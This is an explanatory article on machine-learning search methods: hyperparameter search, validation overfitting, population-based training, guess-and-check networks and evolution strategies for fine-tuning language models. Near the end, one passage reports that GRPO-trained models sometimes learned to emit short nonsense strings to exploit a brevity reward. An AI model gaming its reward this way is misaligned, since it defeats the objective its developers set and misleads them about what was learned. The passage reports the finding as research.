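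The rest of the money went to choosing settings, but also to synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Because experiments often leave processors idle, they probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Still, the estimates show that most of the spending did not go to training the models that the companies released. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026, for all purposes, at about $50 billion, but this total does not show how much will go to experiments.

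### AI agents that run the search

In March 2026 OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a program in which an AI agent runs the outer loop. According to the walkthrough *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures its validation loss. If the loss has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

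*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. This is a useful check, since changes that helped the small model only by luck would probably not have helped the larger one. Critics replied that researchers had automated such searches for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write arbitrary code and learn from previous experiments.

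Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues tested this on Karpathy's own task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026). They gave nine search methods 24 hours of training time each and repeated every search three times. Most methods could change only 14 hyperparameters, but one agent could edit the code freely. The starting configuration scored about 0.991 bits per byte, a form of the loss where lower is better. The table shows five of the results. TPE is a classical method that models which regions of the search space have produced good scores. Centaur is the paper's hybrid, in which a language model revises some of a classical method's proposals.

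| Search method | Best validation score | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent choosing the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Agent editing the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Centaur (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that agents working alone fell short of the best classical method. But the agent that edited code differed from TPE by only 0.0002, far less than the variation between repeats, so the two are tied. The hybrid's lead is larger but is based on three searches.

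More than half of the random configurations needed more memory than the processor had. Neither a gradient step nor a new seed could have corrected this, but TPE learned from earlier failures to avoid most such configurations.

### Overfitting to the validation score

The table reports the same scores that the searches minimized, so they are probably somewhat lower than they would be on new data. A search can overfit its validation data much as gradient descent overfits its training data.

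Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that a hyperparameter search can overfit the validation data. They used kernel ridge regression, a classifier whose weights have an exact solution once its hyperparameters are fixed. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples and tuned the hyperparameters on each by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The average validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise.

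They found the same thing on real data when they compared two versions of the classifier. The search tunes a single scale for all the input features in the first version, and a separate scale for each feature in the second. The second, more flexible version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features and 170 training examples, the flexible version had the better validation score, but its error on new data was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple one. The flexible version was significantly better on only one of thirteen datasets.

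To get a fair estimate of how good the chosen network is, developers can test it on a further held-out set, usually called the test set, which plays no part in training or in the search. If they keep using the test set to choose between models, it becomes a second validation set. When data is too scarce for a fixed test set, Cawley and Talbot recommend nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole search for each split of the data. Neither method improves the network. To reduce overfitting to the validation set, developers can use more validation data, tune fewer hyperparameters or stop the search sooner.

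How much a search can overfit depends on the number of configurations N and the number of validation examples n. For error rates, if the configurations are fixed before the search starts, the lowest validation error understates that configuration's true error by at most

√(ln N / 2n)

on average. With 1,000 configurations, the limit is 23 percentage points for 64 validation examples and 1.9 for 10,000. The limit grows very slowly with N, so a long search is fairly safe if the validation set is large. Methods such as TPE choose new configurations after seeing earlier scores, so the formula does not cover them directly.

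More data cannot fix a validation score that measures the wrong thing. Yandex's team found that loss on held-out text from the training distribution poorly predicted how models would rank on benchmarks. A search that accurately minimized this loss could still have picked a model that was worse for its users.

### Tuning hyperparameters by gradient descent

Nothing so far requires the outer loop to try candidates and discard most of them. Cawley and Talbot's validation score changes smoothly with the hyperparameters, so a gradient method can minimize it directly.

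Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) used gradients to tune the hyperparameters of neural networks. Each training step is differentiable, so they could work backwards through an entire training run and calculate how a small change in each hyperparameter would affect the final validation loss. This let them tune thousands of hyperparameters at once, including a separate learning rate for each stage of training. Later methods save compute by working back through only the last few steps, or by assuming that training has reached a minimum.

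The one-weight example shows the calculation. At λ = 0, training settles at w = 1.2. Increasing λ lowers w at a rate of 1.2, and the held-out loss has a slope of 0.2 with respect to w. The slope of the held-out loss with respect to λ is therefore

0.2 × (−1.2) = −0.24

The slope of the held-out loss with respect to λ is negative, so gradient descent on that loss increases λ and stops at the right value, 0.2. At the same point, the penalized training loss has a slope of ½ × 1.2² = +0.72, so gradient descent on it decreases λ. The two cases use the same algorithm and differ only in the objective.

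An outer loop therefore need not involve selection. A line search, for example, selects without an outer loop, inside a single run, by trying several step sizes along the gradient and keeping the one that lowers the training loss most. Because it uses no held-out data, it cannot show that weight decay is useful.

Trying candidates works where gradients don't. There is no slope between a network with 12 layers and one with 13, or between a run that fits in memory and one that crashes. Kwok and colleagues also found that early training is so sensitive that a tiny change can send a run to a different region. A slope calculated through thousands of steps may therefore be a poor guide to any change of useful size. Tuning thousands of hyperparameters on one validation set also makes overfitting more likely, and the outer gradient steps need their own learning rate, which someone has to choose.

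## What changes when selection happens during training?

In best-of-N selection and most hyperparameter searches, each run starts from untrained weights, and a failed run contributes at most a score to the search. Population-based training (PBT) instead trains many networks at once and periodically replaces the weak ones with altered copies of the strong ones.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced population-based training (PBT) in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to combine the advantages of parallel and sequential search. A parallel search finishes in the time of one run, but no run benefits from what the others have found. A sequential search uses the results of earlier runs but has to wait for each one to finish. PBT takes about as long as a single run and adjusts the hyperparameters during training.

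### The algorithm

Each member of the population is a network with its own weights θ and its own hyperparameters h. Every member repeats five steps:

1. **Train.** Take gradient steps using the current settings.
2. **Evaluate.** Measure the network's score p, for example on validation data or in a game.
3. **Check readiness.** Keep training unless enough steps have passed since the last check.
4. **Exploit.** Compare p with the other members' scores. A weak member copies the weights and settings of a better one.
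5. **Explore.** Change the copied settings slightly, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.

In pseudocode, one common version looks like this:

```
start N networks with random weights θ and random settings h
until the training budget runs out, for each network in parallel:
    θ ← several gradient steps from θ, using h
    p ← score of θ
    if ready and p is in the bottom 20% of the population:
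        pick a random network from the top 20%
        copy its θ and h
        multiply each setting in h by 0.8 or 1.2
return the network with the highest p
```

In another version, a member compares its last ten game scores with those of a randomly chosen member, and copies that member only if a statistical test shows that its scores are significantly better. This gives some protection against copying a network that was merely lucky in its evaluation.

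The gradient steps still follow the training loss. Only the copying depends on p, so p need not have a gradient.

### Four members, two rounds

In a small example, four members train on the same parabola as before, L(x) = ½x², where each gradient step multiplies x by 1 − η. They all start at x = 10 but have different learning rates η. After every two gradient steps, the worst member copies the best and changes its learning rate.

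| Member | Rate in round 1 | x after round 1 | Rate in round 2 | x after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 6.56 |
| B | 0.3 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 2.40 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| D | 2.5 | 22.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

Member D diverges in the first round. It then copies C's position, 2.5, and C's learning rate, 0.5, and a coin flip raises D's rate to 0.6. By the end of the second round, D has overtaken C. Member A is now the worst, so it copies D, and its learning rate becomes either 0.48 or 0.72. Three of the four members now descend from C.

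If the coin flip had lowered D's learning rate to 0.4, D would have ended the round at 0.90, behind C. The population would have lost little, because C continued training at its own rate.

Without copying, D would have reached 50.6, and the best of the four would have been C at 0.63. D's result instead comes from two steps at a rate of 0.5 followed by two at 0.6, a schedule that nobody chose in advance. On this function the schedule is unnecessary, since a fixed rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. Schedules matter when the best setting changes during training, as the best learning rate usually does.

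### How selection accumulates

Suppose training has K stages, a network gets through each with probability q, and failing any stage ruins the run. Keeping the best of N independent runs succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q^K)^N

If failed members copy a successful one after every stage, training fails only when all N members fail in the same stage. The probability of success becomes

(1 − (1 − q)^N)^K

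With ten stages, a 50% chance of passing each, and eight networks, the first formula gives 0.8% and the second gives 96%. Both methods train eight networks for the same time, but PBT starts each stage from networks that have passed all the earlier ones. One choice among eight supplies at most 3 bits of selection, while ten such rounds can supply up to 30.

The calculation assumes that members fail independently and that each failure shows in the score as soon as it happens. When these conditions hold, PBT can repair a member by overwriting it during training, whether the member diverged, drew a bad learning rate, or had bad luck exploring a game.

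Like restarts, PBT cannot repair a flaw that every member shares. A population made up of Song and colleagues' three unstable runs would have had no healthy member to copy. PBT also cannot correct a setting it does not tune. Some settings, such as network depth, are hard to include because the weights of a 12-layer network do not fit a 13-layer one. If the score rewards a shortcut, selection will favour it in every round.

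### The original experiments

Jaderberg and colleagues tested PBT on reinforcement-learning agents, a translation model and an image generator. They trained the agents on DeepMind Lab (a set of 3D mazes and puzzles), Atari games and small tasks in the strategy game StarCraft II.

The translation model's score was BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The image generator was a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Its Inception score is calculated from an image classifier's outputs for the generated images, and higher is better.

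| Task | Members | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels | 40 | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | 147% of human score | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 small tasks | 30 | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English to German translation | 32 | 22.30 BLEU | 22.65 BLEU |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score 6.45 | 6.89 |

For the games and the translation task, the baseline is a random search with the same number of networks, each trained for the same number of steps. The table therefore compares PBT with a best-of-N search, not just with a single run.

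The gains were uneven. The score on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man rose from 6,506 to 9,001, but the score on one DeepMind Lab level fell from 39.0 to 36.7. In translation, the model's original settings scored 21.23 after the same amount of training, so random search alone accounted for about three quarters of the total improvement.

The image generator's baseline used the best of several learning-rate schedules the team had tried. PBT selected networks using a similar score from a different, smaller classifier, to avoid overfitting to the reported score. The score used for selection rose by 0.42 and the reported score by 0.44, so the improvement was not an artefact of selecting on the first score.

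In translation, PBT also found a learning-rate schedule much like the hand-tuned one. The rate began very low, jumped by three orders of magnitude and then decayed. The schedule for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was less conventional. The dropout rate rose almost tenfold, returned to its starting value and then slowly climbed again.

### Copying weights, copying settings

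PBT could be useful because it spreads good weights or because it finds good settings. The 2017 paper illustrates the value of copying weights with a toy problem that has two parameters and two workers. The true objective is to bring both parameters from 0.9 to zero, but the first worker's gradient affects only the first parameter and the second worker's affects only the second. Alone, each worker can reduce only one parameter. If the second worker copies the first's parameter values and keeps its own gradient direction, it can reduce the second parameter from a point where the first is already small. In this example, most of the gain comes from copying parameter values, and changing the gradient directions adds only a little.

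On DeepMind Lab, Jaderberg and colleagues tested the two parts separately with 20 members on four levels. Averaging their results over the levels gives:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random search | 57.5 |
| PBT that copies only settings | 43.4 |
| PBT that copies only weights | 55.3 |
| Full PBT | 68.4 |

Copying weights alone helped on two of these four levels, hurt on the other two, and averaged slightly less than random search, although according to the paper it gives some improvement. The combination did best, but the results include no measure of variation between repeats.

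The team also trained agents with PBT's final settings fixed throughout training. These agents did worse than full PBT, so PBT's advantage did not come only from finding a good final combination of settings.

Population size mattered too. On Ms. Pac-Man, where the team repeated each experiment three times, ten members were too few:

| Members | Random search | PBT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,635 | 5,509 |
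| 20 | 5,280 | 5,714 |
| 40 | 6,177 | 8,124 |
| 80 | 6,506 | 9,001 |

A small population can settle on a mediocre early leader before a better one emerges. The team found that 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent gains across its experiments.

### One surviving ancestor

Because each copy has a single parent, researchers can draw a family tree of the population. Jaderberg and colleagues did this for the image generators and for an Atari experiment. In each case, all the networks remaining at the end descended from a single initial network, although several other families had lasted for a long time.

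Copying tends to eliminate families even when no network is better than any other, because a family can't return once its last member copies a network from another family. So this ancestor may not have had the best start.

The population of image generators had 45 members and went through about 200 rounds of selection, with the bottom nine copying from the top nine. Even if the rankings had been random, all the members would have descended from a single starting member after roughly 150 rounds on average. The survival of only one ancestor is therefore weak evidence that its starting weights were special.

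Losing families also makes the final networks less varied. If copies made after early training stay in one region of weight space, as they did in experiments by Frankle and Dziugaite's team, a population of close relatives may be little more varied than one run. Someone who later chooses among the networks with a new test, such as McCoy's test of grammar, would have fewer meaningfully different options than with independent runs.

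A softer selection rule can slow this loss. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) mathematically analyses a version in which a network's chance of being copied is proportional to exp(F), where F is its score. A network that scores one unit higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be copied, but the weaker one still has some chance.

In the family tree of image generators, almost every model improved on its parent. But in the tree for the Atari game, changes to the settings sometimes caused a sharp drop in score, even late in training, and the population recovered by copying members whose scores had not dropped.

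### Capture the Flag

So far, the outer loop has mostly adjusted how the inner loop trains. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), it also adjusted the objective that the inner loop maximized.

The agents played Capture the Flag, a team game in the 3D world of Quake III. To score, a player takes the flag from the opponents' base and carries it home. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Agents saw only the screen's pixels and the game points, and the maps changed from match to match.

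Winning was the real objective, but a match involves thousands of actions and ends with a single result. Agents rewarded only for that result learned nothing. They needed rewards for events during the match, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, but it wasn't obvious how much each event should be worth.

They let PBT decide. Each agent had a table w of internal rewards, one for each of 13 kinds of event. If ρ_t is the event at time t, the inner loop used reinforcement learning to maximize

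J_inner = E[Σ γ^t w(ρ_t)]

where E denotes an average over matches and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The outer loop adjusted w and other hyperparameters to maximize

J_outer = P(the agent's team wins)

Thirty agents trained by playing with and against one another. The system periodically estimated how often a team of one agent would beat a team of another, and used a 70% threshold to decide whether the losing agent should copy the better one's network, internal rewards and hyperparameters. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and the agent played at least 1,000 games before any further changes.

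The internal rewards changed considerably over 450,000 games. Early on, agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, and the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. Agents also defended their home base more often towards the end.

This is the clearest case of an outer loop setting the inner loop's target. An agent that received too much reward for picking up flags could become very good at collecting that reward and still lose matches. Gradient steps would not correct this, because they optimize the reward the agent is given. The outer loop could correct it by replacing the agent's rewards.

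In Flint's terms, PBT kept retargeting the inner loop, much as a hyperparameter search does when it changes the strength of weight decay. But people still chose the outer target, which was winning, and the 13 events that could earn a reward.

The finished agents beat strong human players. A team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game, on average, than a team of two agents. Two professional games testers won only 25% of their matches on changing maps, even after twelve hours of practice. But on one fixed map, they learned the agents' preferred routes and could win consistently after six hours.

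Some of the agents' advantage over humans came from speed and aim. The agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit 80% of their targets, compared with 48%. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level, the agents still won more often.

The contribution of the evolved rewards is less clear. An agent that trained against itself with the game's standard points levelled off below strong human players. But the full agents also had a different memory system and a population of opponents, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rewards. Jaderberg and Czarnecki's team list the loss of diversity and PBT's greediness among their method's limitations.

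### Greedy selection

PBT is greedy because it copies whichever network scores best now, even if another would do better later. For example, lowering the learning rate often improves the score at once, but lowering it too early slows the rest of training.

A loss with two weights, ½x² + ½(0.01)y², shows why. The x direction is steep, and noise in its gradient (with variance 1) keeps x jittering around its best value. The y direction is a hundred times flatter, and y starts at 10. Lowering the learning rate from 1 to 0.1 reduces the average loss added by the jitter from 0.5 to 0.03, but y then moves about a tenth as fast.

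| Schedule | Average loss after 100 steps | Average loss after 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of 0.1 throughout | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Rate of 1 for 200 steps, then 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

A population that compared scores after 100 steps would overwrite the network on the better schedule.

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, found the same thing in practice when they used PBT to set the learning rate of an ImageNet classifier. Each experiment trained 50 networks, and PBT lowered the rate almost from the start. New networks trained with the schedules it found reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

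FIRE PBT divides the population into groups. One group runs ordinary PBT and selects for current accuracy. The other groups, called parents, select networks for how quickly they would improve if they switched to the next group's settings.

FIRE PBT measures how fast networks improve by using extra workers called evaluators. Each evaluator copies a parent network's weights, continues training with the best settings from the next group, and records its accuracy. FIRE PBT compares evaluators over stretches of training where their accuracy is similar, and favours the parent whose copy improves faster. If an evaluator does significantly better than the network whose settings it used, that network copies the evaluator's weights.

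In the two-weight example, an evaluator could copy the weights from the fast schedule at step 100 and lower the learning rate to 0.1. The copy's loss would fall from 0.57 to 0.09 within 25 steps, revealing progress that the jitter had hidden.

On ImageNet, schedules from FIRE PBT reached 76.5% accuracy, about the same as the hand-tuned schedule. FIRE PBT also learned faster and scored higher than ordinary PBT on two simulated walking tasks. The method relies on the assumption that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will finish with the higher score, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

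PB2, a 2020 variant of PBT, replaces random changes to the hyperparameters with a statistical model that predicts which new values will work, according to *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025). The 2025 method restarts one small population, reusing information from before each restart, to find a good interval between rounds of selection. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) reports that population methods can significantly improve reinforcement learning even without hyperparameter tuning. It attributes part of PBT's benefit to replacing unlucky agents with luckier ones.

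### PBT for language models

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) tested PBT on reinforcement learning for language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Each population had eight members, all starting from the same base model. They compared PBT with eight independent runs that used the same compute.

The team restricted copying in PBT because validation scores for language models are noisy and frequent copying reduces diversity. Only members in the bottom quarter can change. A member copies another only if its score trails the best by more than both one standard deviation of the population's scores and 5% of the best score. Otherwise, it may keep its weights and change only its settings. Members can also copy earlier checkpoints that match or beat the current best, which works much like a rollback.

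In one experiment on logic puzzles, the researchers started from settings they had tuned by hand. In another, they deliberately chose plausible but poor settings, including a learning rate twice as high. The table gives test accuracy near the end of training. "Best member" means the member with the highest validation score.

| Method | Tuned settings: average | Tuned settings: best member | Poor settings: average | Poor settings: best member |
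|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| PBT with fixed settings | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Full PBT | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

With the poor settings, all eight independent runs improved at first and then deteriorated, so choosing the best of them barely helped. Copying weights during training, with the settings unchanged, recovered most of the lost performance, and changing the settings recovered most of the rest. With tuned settings, PBT was no better than picking the best of eight independent runs.

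The paper's main comparisons use the average of all eight members. This favours PBT, because its weak members keep turning into copies of strong ones. A developer who will use only one network should compare the best members, and there the results are mixed:

| Test | Best of eight independent runs | Best PBT member |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (mixed reasoning tasks) | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| AppWorld, normal tasks | 78.5% | 86.9% |
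| AppWorld, challenge tasks | 68.4% | 64.2% |

AppWorld tests agents that write code to complete everyday tasks in simulated apps. Xu and colleagues trained eight Nemotron runs separately, most with varied starting settings, and the best scored 60.0%. A second PBT experiment with a new seed scored 60.1%. Much of PBT's apparent advantage over independent runs could therefore have come from trying different settings rather than from copying between runs.

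Other experiments on Nemotron help separate the causes of PBT's gain. When members could change their settings but never copy one another, their average was 52.2%, compared with 60.6% for full PBT and 49.3% for the original independent runs. Fixing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model answers during a test, lowered PBT's average to 58.6%, so a little of the gain may have come from the temperature used in testing. Independent runs that used a typical combination of PBT's final settings from the start did better than the original ones but worse than PBT.

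This differs from the ImageNet result, where a new network trained on a schedule found by FIRE PBT did about as well as the network from the original search. The schedule seems to have been the useful result of that search. In reinforcement learning for language models, the copied weights also appear to matter, perhaps because a run that has deteriorated often cannot recover with further training. The comparison is imperfect because the Nemotron test reused one fixed set of final settings, not the whole schedule.

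### Where developers use PBT

Most of PBT's prominent successes are in reinforcement learning for games and robots. Besides Capture the Flag, Xu and colleagues point to an agent that reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II and to a later version of PBT for controlling robot hands and arms. These tasks suit the method because training is unstable, the best settings change over time, and the score that matters is often easy to measure.

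The same paper says that PBT has seen little use in training language models after pretraining. It is unclear how often companies use it internally. For pretraining very large models, compute is a serious obstacle, since even a population of eight needs eight times as much as a single run. The developers of OPT-175B and K2-Horizon relied instead on rollbacks, which don't require training several models at once.

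## How far can selection get without gradients?

Population-based training still relies on gradient steps between rounds of copying. To test what selection can do alone, we can remove those steps and search only by trying different weights and scoring the results.

### The cost of guessing

Suppose a fraction 2^(−k) of all possible weight settings is good enough. Random guessing then needs 2^k attempts on average to find one. With k = 20 that is about a million attempts, which is feasible for a small network. With k = 100 it is about 10^30, and a computer that tested a billion networks a second would need 40 trillion years.

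Searching a grid takes no less compute. Ten values for each of 100 weights make 10^100 combinations, so picking one takes 332 bits of selection. Suppose the loss is a bowl with the same curvature c in every direction. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5/c then halves the error in all 100 weights at every step, so four steps shrink it to a sixteenth, which is about as precise as the grid. A gradient step can achieve much more than one guess because the gradient contains a separate slope for every weight, while a score is a single number.

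This advantage depends on the slope leading towards the target. If the loss were flat everywhere except for one narrow hole, gradient steps would make no progress and guessing would do no worse. How far selection gets therefore depends mostly on how common good weights are where it searches.

### Guessing the weights of small networks

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found networks by guess-and-check, repeatedly drawing all the weights at random until a network labeled every training example correctly. The paper's slides show the method on a task with two kinds of handwritten digit and only 16 training examples.

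The arithmetic explains why the task had to be so small. If a random network were equally likely to produce any labelling, it would get 16 two-way labels right once in 65,536 attempts. For 100 examples with ten possible labels each, the figure would be once in 10^100. (Real networks produce some labellings far more often than others, so these are only rough guides.)

On tasks this small, Chiang and colleagues report that the guessed networks classified new images about as accurately as networks trained with SGD. Wider guessed networks did better than narrower ones, as is usually the case with gradient descent.

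For larger tasks, the team used searches that improve one network step by step. Pattern search changes a single weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random changes to the best network so far. The team ran both on 100 to 1,000 examples from MNIST (handwritten digits) and from CIFAR-10. They also used pattern search to train a larger network, a ResNet-12, on five examples of each class. Test accuracy was again similar to SGD's, but even the largest of these tasks used only 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

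### The volume argument

Most networks large enough to fit their training data could also fit it in ways that fail on new data. One common explanation for why this rarely happens is that gradient descent is biased toward simple solutions. Another, the volume argument, is that weight settings that generalize well take up most of the space of settings that fit the training data, so almost any method that fits the data will probably find one.

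Guess-and-check tests this directly because it is not biased toward any of the weight settings that fit. Pattern search and random greedy search are weaker tests because each follows a path through weight space and could be biased toward some of those settings.

An earlier paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), compared two probabilities for each function f that a network might learn from a training set S:

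- P_B(f|S), the probability that a network with random weights computes f, given that it fits S perfectly
- P_SGD(f|S), the probability that a network trained with SGD until it fits S perfectly computes f

Across several standard networks and datasets, the probability that SGD finds a given function was strongly correlated with the probability of getting that function by random sampling. In both cases, a tiny fraction of the possible functions accounted for most of the probability, and these functions tended to be simple. The paper concludes that SGD is not the main reason networks favour functions that generalize, though it also finds smaller, "second order" differences between SGD and random sampling.

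There are reasons to expect such differences. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) had already shown that SGD would sample weights as Bayesian statistics prescribes only if its gradient noise were equally strong in every direction, the same everywhere in weight space, and of one particular overall strength. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee these conditions. The edge of stability is another reason, because gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness stays well above 2/η, while a random guess can land there.

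Theorists have since made the volume argument more precise. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies a hypothetical learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. Nobody could run it on a realistic problem, but it shows what happens when the optimizer has no bias toward particular solutions.

They assume that a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, could explain the data, and that the learner uses a much larger one, of width W and depth D. With n training examples, the probability of a wrong prediction on new data is then at most about

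wdWD / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. If the small network has width 10 and depth 3, and the large one has width 1,000 and depth 10, then wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The amount of data the learner needs is therefore tied to a much smaller number than the network's size.

The proof relies on the many ways of embedding a small network in a large one. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. A large network has many spare units, so each good small network corresponds to an enormous number of good large ones. Earlier proofs assumed that weights come from a fixed list of values. With continuous weights, the networks whose spare units have outgoing weights of exactly zero occupy zero volume in weight space, so Madhow and Wang had to show that the network still works when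 every weight shifts slightly.

The bound gets worse as the network gets wider, although the guessed digit classifiers improved. Both can be true because the bound only limits how bad the result can be. The theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent does better than random choice. Madhow and Wang cite a large body of work in which gradient methods tend to find weights that are small, low-rank or in flat regions.

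If the volume argument is right, gradient descent mainly makes it possible to find a network that fits the data in a reasonable time, and does less to make that network generalize. The experiments support this for small networks and small datasets, but nobody can run guess-and-check on large networks to compare.

### Evolution strategies

The most successful gradient-free method at larger scales is a family of algorithms called evolution strategies (ES). In the usual modern version, each step makes N copies of a network, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores them all. The update is

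θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, zᵢ is how far that copy's score was above or below the average, and α sets the step size. Noise that raised the score counts positively and noise that lowered it counts negatively.

Despite their name, evolution strategies are closer to gradient descent than to natural selection. No copy survives to the next round. Over a small enough region, the score changes almost linearly with the weights, so a copy's score depends almost entirely on how far its noise moved it along the gradient. Averaging the noise, weighted by the scores, cancels out the parts that point in other directions and leaves an estimate of the gradient. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that as the number of weights d grows, the average update converges to the true gradient, provided the noise shrinks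 faster than 1/√d.

In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) averaged 8,192 random directions and compared the result with the exact gradient, computed by backpropagation, for two blocks of 256 weights from a language model. The cosine similarity was between 0.980 and 0.984, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

Their formula for the sampling error explains the small shortfall. If the score is locally linear and a layer has d weights, the expected squared error of the estimate is about (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. This implies a cosine similarity of roughly

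1 / √(1 + (d + 1)/N)

which is 0.985 for these blocks. (The researchers also used cheaper kinds of noise, for which the formula gives slightly lower values.)

The same formula shows how much evolution strategies gain by averaging instead of selecting. In a network with a million weights, the weighted average of 1,000 random changes has a cosine similarity of about 0.03 with the gradient. The best single change has an expected similarity of about 0.003, since the best of 1,000 is 3.2 standard deviations above average and one standard deviation is 1/√d, or 0.001. A step along the average therefore improves the score about ten times as much as an equally long step along the best change, and a step of the same length along the true gradient improves it about thirty times as much as the step along the average.

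One advantage of evolution strategies over exact gradients is that the score need not be smooth. Suppose an answer counts as correct only when a weight is above 0. At a weight of −1, the slope of this score is zero, so a gradient step does nothing. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 1, 16% of the copies get the answer right, and the score-weighted average moves the weight upwards. The algorithm follows the slope of the score averaged over noisy copies of the current weights.

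### Reinforcement learning before language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) credits Salimans and colleagues with first scaling evolution strategies to deep networks, in 2017. The 2017 results on simulated control tasks and video games were comparable to those of standard reinforcement learning. The networks had at most a few million weights. The populations were large, but Qiu and colleagues give a size of 10,000, while Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440.

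Also in 2017, Such and colleagues trained networks of up to about four million weights with a genetic algorithm that used only mutation. This is much closer to pure selection, because the algorithm copies and mutates its best networks without averaging them into a gradient. As in population-based training, copying lets it build on the gains of earlier rounds. The results were encouraging, but in 2024 another team fine-tuned about 9.5 million weights of a language model with a genetic algorithm, and it did worse than Adam.

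In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) cite a 2018 paper by Mania and colleagues as further evidence that sequential random search can compete with reinforcement learning on control problems.

Reinforcement learning suits gradient-free search because its own gradients are noisy estimates from sampled actions. Gradient-free search gives up more in ordinary supervised training, where backpropagation computes the exact gradient for each batch.

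### Fine-tuning language models

Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with a population of only 30, although researchers had long assumed that the method would not work with billions of weights. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They compared the results with those of GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning method, giving every method the same number of training-example evaluations.

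| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (better of two group sizes) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models tested, including the four above. The evolution runs all used the same hyperparameters, while each reinforcement-learning experiment had its own small hyperparameter search.

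The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, with four runs per setting. The standard deviation of the reward was at most 0.008 with evolution strategies and at least 0.038 with GRPO. With little or no penalty for drifting away from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to output short strings of nonsense symbols, while those trained with evolution strategies never did. The researchers suggest that this kind of reward hacking is harder to reach when training rewards many networks with similar weights. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task and one model.

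Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, which speeds up evolution strategies by simplifying the random noise added to the model's weights. For a square layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, it draws 8,192 random numbers for each copy of the model instead of 16.8 million, and multiplies them in pairs to produce noise for every weight. This shortcut increases the sampling variance by only 0.098%, according to Kaya and Hashemi's formula.

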